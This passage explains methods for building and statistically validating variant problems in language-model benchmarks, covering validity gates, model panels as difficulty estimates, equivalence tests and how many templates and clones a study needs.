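The models' wrong answers were more informative than their scores. In one problem, a 250-kilogram boat coasts at 3 metres per second through 5 metres of water, which drags on it with a force of 150 newtons. It then runs into an elastic net, which stretches 2 metres before the boat stops. The drag continues while the net stretches, so it acts over 7 metres, and the net's spring constant is 37.5 newtons per metre. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B overlooked the last 2 metres of drag, which gives 187.5 newtons per metre. Students also did unusually badly on this clone, perhaps because they made the same mistake.

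Another clone had a stunt performer fall 15 metres onto a mat, without making clear where the 15 metres ended. The models did badly on it, but the students' scores were normal. Students had asked about the distance during the exam, and the instructor had explained it to everyone.

### A fixed panel and a validity gate

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of models for the opposite purpose, to make variants as hard as possible while keeping the task the same. It starts from 12 pairs of programming problems. In each pair, one problem has a fast solution and the other is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on large cases. For example, a program can quickly decide whether two colours are enough to colour a network so that no linked points match, but the same question about three colours is NP-complete.

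Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites each problem to remove the textbook wording. A rewrite has to pass what Sayeedi and colleagues call a validity gate:

- A reference program must reproduce the output of every example in the new text.
- The input format and all limits must stay the same, and the text must not name the algorithm.
- A model outside the panel must solve the new version.
- A model from another company must give the text high enough marks for clarity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness. High marks can't make up for failing any of the other checks.

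Four coding models then attempt the rewrite, and Gemini revises it until all four fail, for up to ten rounds. The four models stay the same throughout, so a drop in their scores can't come from a change in which models are tested.

The method made the problems harder for models outside the panel. Averaged over twelve such models, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 41.9 percent on the NP-complete problems and from 86.0 to 56.4 percent on their easier partners. Some of the twelve are closely related to panel members, though. The panel's own drop would be weaker evidence, because Gemini stopped only when the panel failed, and a model can fail by chance.

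Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that models often recognise familiar problems instead of reasoning about their structure. The drop also fits a simpler explanation, that the rewriting made the problems harder. Some of the rewriting strategies state limits indirectly, so the reader has to derive them, or make a hard problem look as if it had an easy shortcut. The finished texts average 378 words. People would probably find them harder too, but the study didn't test people.

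Three students compared 480 of the 2,114 rewrites with their originals and judged that 20 had changed the task or introduced an error. The researchers removed those 20. If the 1,634 unchecked rewrites are faulty at the same rate, about 70 faulty problems remain.

A researcher who wants variants of equal difficulty can use the gate and the fixed panel, but should compare the panel's scores on the variants with its scores on fresh baseline items rather than on the published originals. The panel may have memorised the originals, and tuning the variants until it scores as well on them would then remove the variants that reveal the memorisation.

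### Can a panel stand in for people, or for the model under test?

Models can give a rough idea of which questions people find hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), open models played students answering questions from a national mathematics assessment in the United States. The difficulties estimated this way correlated with the real ones at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Google's Gemma models, which were weaker at mathematics, predicted how hard students found the questions better than the stronger Llama and Qwen models did. Directly asking a model to rate a question's difficulty worked poorly.

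Estimates can be wrong even when the correlation is high. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models often preserve much of the order of difficulty but put the questions in the wrong place on the scale and too close together. Ranking clones of one problem is also much harder than ranking the questions of a whole exam, because the clones differ far less in difficulty. This may be why the physics correlations were so much lower.

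A panel of models is also an unreliable guide to how hard a question is for another model. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) rated a question's difficulty for one model by how many of three others solved it. Right and wrong answers correlated at only 0.40 to 0.52 between any two of the four models. In one experiment, *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, tuned easy, medium and hard settings to one model, Qwen3.5-27B. That model solved 55 percent of the medium cipher puzzles, while a Gemini model solved 80 percent and a DeepSeek model 91 percent.

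So a panel can find confusing wording with little effort, but it can't show that clones are equally hard for anyone else. Supporting a claim about people requires a pilot with people. For the model under test, the direct evidence is its own scores on the fresh baseline items and the variants. If the researcher uses those scores to reject clones, the final result should come from new clones.

### Discarding clones or modelling them

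Researchers should fix the rule for rejecting variants before seeing the results. In the study that gave GSM8K problems new stories, a stricter filter raised the average gap from 2.3 to 12 points. The same rule must also apply to the baseline items, because removing only the hardest variants would automatically shrink the gap.

With ten or twenty answers per clone, many of the clones that look hardest do so by chance, so they need a second pilot. It makes sense to discard a clone when it has an identifiable fault, such as an ambiguous clause or an extra step. Other clones can stay, and a mixed model like the one Długosz and colleagues used can allow for differences between families and for recorded features such as the size of the numbers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST,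 shows that such models can also estimate each item's difficulty. An analysis of differential item functioning can find clones that are unusually hard for one group of solvers.

### Showing that a gap is small

After these checks, a researcher may want to show that two sets of items are equally hard for a group of solvers, or that a model does equally well on both. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a study can miss a real one. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems built from templates, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a study will detect 80 percent of the time. If the gap varies across templates with a standard deviation of 15 points, that difference is 4.2 points for a study with 100 templates. The same study would miss a real gap of 3 points about half the time.

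Equivalence testing checks whether the difference lies inside a margin the researcher set in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, traces the idea to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual method uses two one-sided tests. For a margin of 2 points, one checks whether the gap is below 2 and the other checks whether it is above −2. If both are significant at the 5 percent level, the gap is small enough to treat as zero for the purpose at hand. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2.

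The equivalence margin should depend on the size of the gap the researcher wants to interpret. NOLLI found the English and Korean versions of its puzzles equivalent for 12 models, using a margin of 10 points. That margin may be reasonable for comparing broad difficulty levels. But the median gap on GSM-Symbolic was about 6 points, so a test with a 10-point margin could count a gap of that size as equivalence.

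Suppose again that the gap varies across templates with a standard deviation of *s* = 15 points. With *n* templates, the 90 percent interval extends on either side of the observed gap by

$$1.645 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Templates | 90% interval | Chance of showing equality within 2 points if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±2.5 | 0% |
| 200 | ±1.7 | 19% |
| 400 | ±1.2 | 69% |
| 800 | ±0.9 | 97% |

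With 100 templates, the interval is too wide for the test to succeed even if the observed gap is zero. With 400, the test succeeds if the observed gap is below about 0.8 points. An 80 percent chance of success takes about 480 templates if the true gap is zero and about 1,400 if it is 1 point.

Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to models shrunk to save memory. Two compressed versions of one Qwen model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 GSM8K problems, but between the two versions 9.1 percent of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. Clones can likewise produce a small overall difference in score when some families become harder and others easier.

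Singh calculates that an 80 percent chance of showing equality within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. That is too few, because Singh's formula only accounts for the result falling outside the margin on one side, and when the true difference is zero it can fall outside on either. Lakens's formula accounts for both sides and gives about 3,780 problems. With 2,730, the chance of success would be about 60 percent.

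### Why more clones per template help little

A template can produce thousands of clones for almost nothing, so it is tempting to narrow the interval that way. But the gaps of individual templates vary for two reasons. The change really does affect some templates more than others, and each template's gap also contains chance error because the model answers only so many of its items. More clones reduce only the chance error:

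$$s^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{v}{k_b} + \frac{v}{k_v}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the templates' true gaps, *k*<sub>b</sub> and *k*<sub>v</sub> are the numbers of baseline items and variants per template, and *v* is the chance variance of a single answer. If τ is 14 points and *v* is 0.0725, which is typical of a template that the model solves about 92 percent of the time, then with 50 baseline items and 50 variants per template, *s* is the 15 points used above.

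| Templates | Baseline items per template | Variants per template | Total questions | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 5,100 | ±5.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 10,000 | ±2.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | ±2.3 |
| 400 | 12 | 13 | 10,000 | ±1.5 |
| 400 | 50 | 50 | 40,000 | ±1.2 |

Using four times as many clones narrows the interval from 2.5 points to 2.3, and adding more clones would not bring it below 2.3. Spreading the original 10,000 questions over 400 templates narrows it to 1.5. The interval is widest when each template has one baseline item, which is how GSM-Symbolic uses its originals.

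Counting every clone as a separate piece of evidence ignores the correlation between a model's results on related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as one observation if a model always gets them all right or all wrong, and as separate observations if its results on them are unrelated. The reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic accounts for this correlation by resampling whole templates.

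More clones do help if the researcher cares only about these 100 templates. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, the NIST publication distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, the true differences between templates no longer add uncertainty, and 50 items of each kind give an interval of about ±0.9 points. An interval that narrow could show that the average gap on these templates is under 2 points, but not that new templates would have the same gap.

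### What to report

A report of results on variants should state:

- the ability that the test should measure, and whether it includes arithmetic
- the features that vary, their ranges, and where the original falls within them
- the number of templates, and of baseline items and variants per template
- who checked the wording, answers and difficulty, what they rejected and by what rule
- the gap with an interval calculated over templates, the margin chosen in advance, and how many families became harder or easier
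- where to find the templates and the model's result on every item
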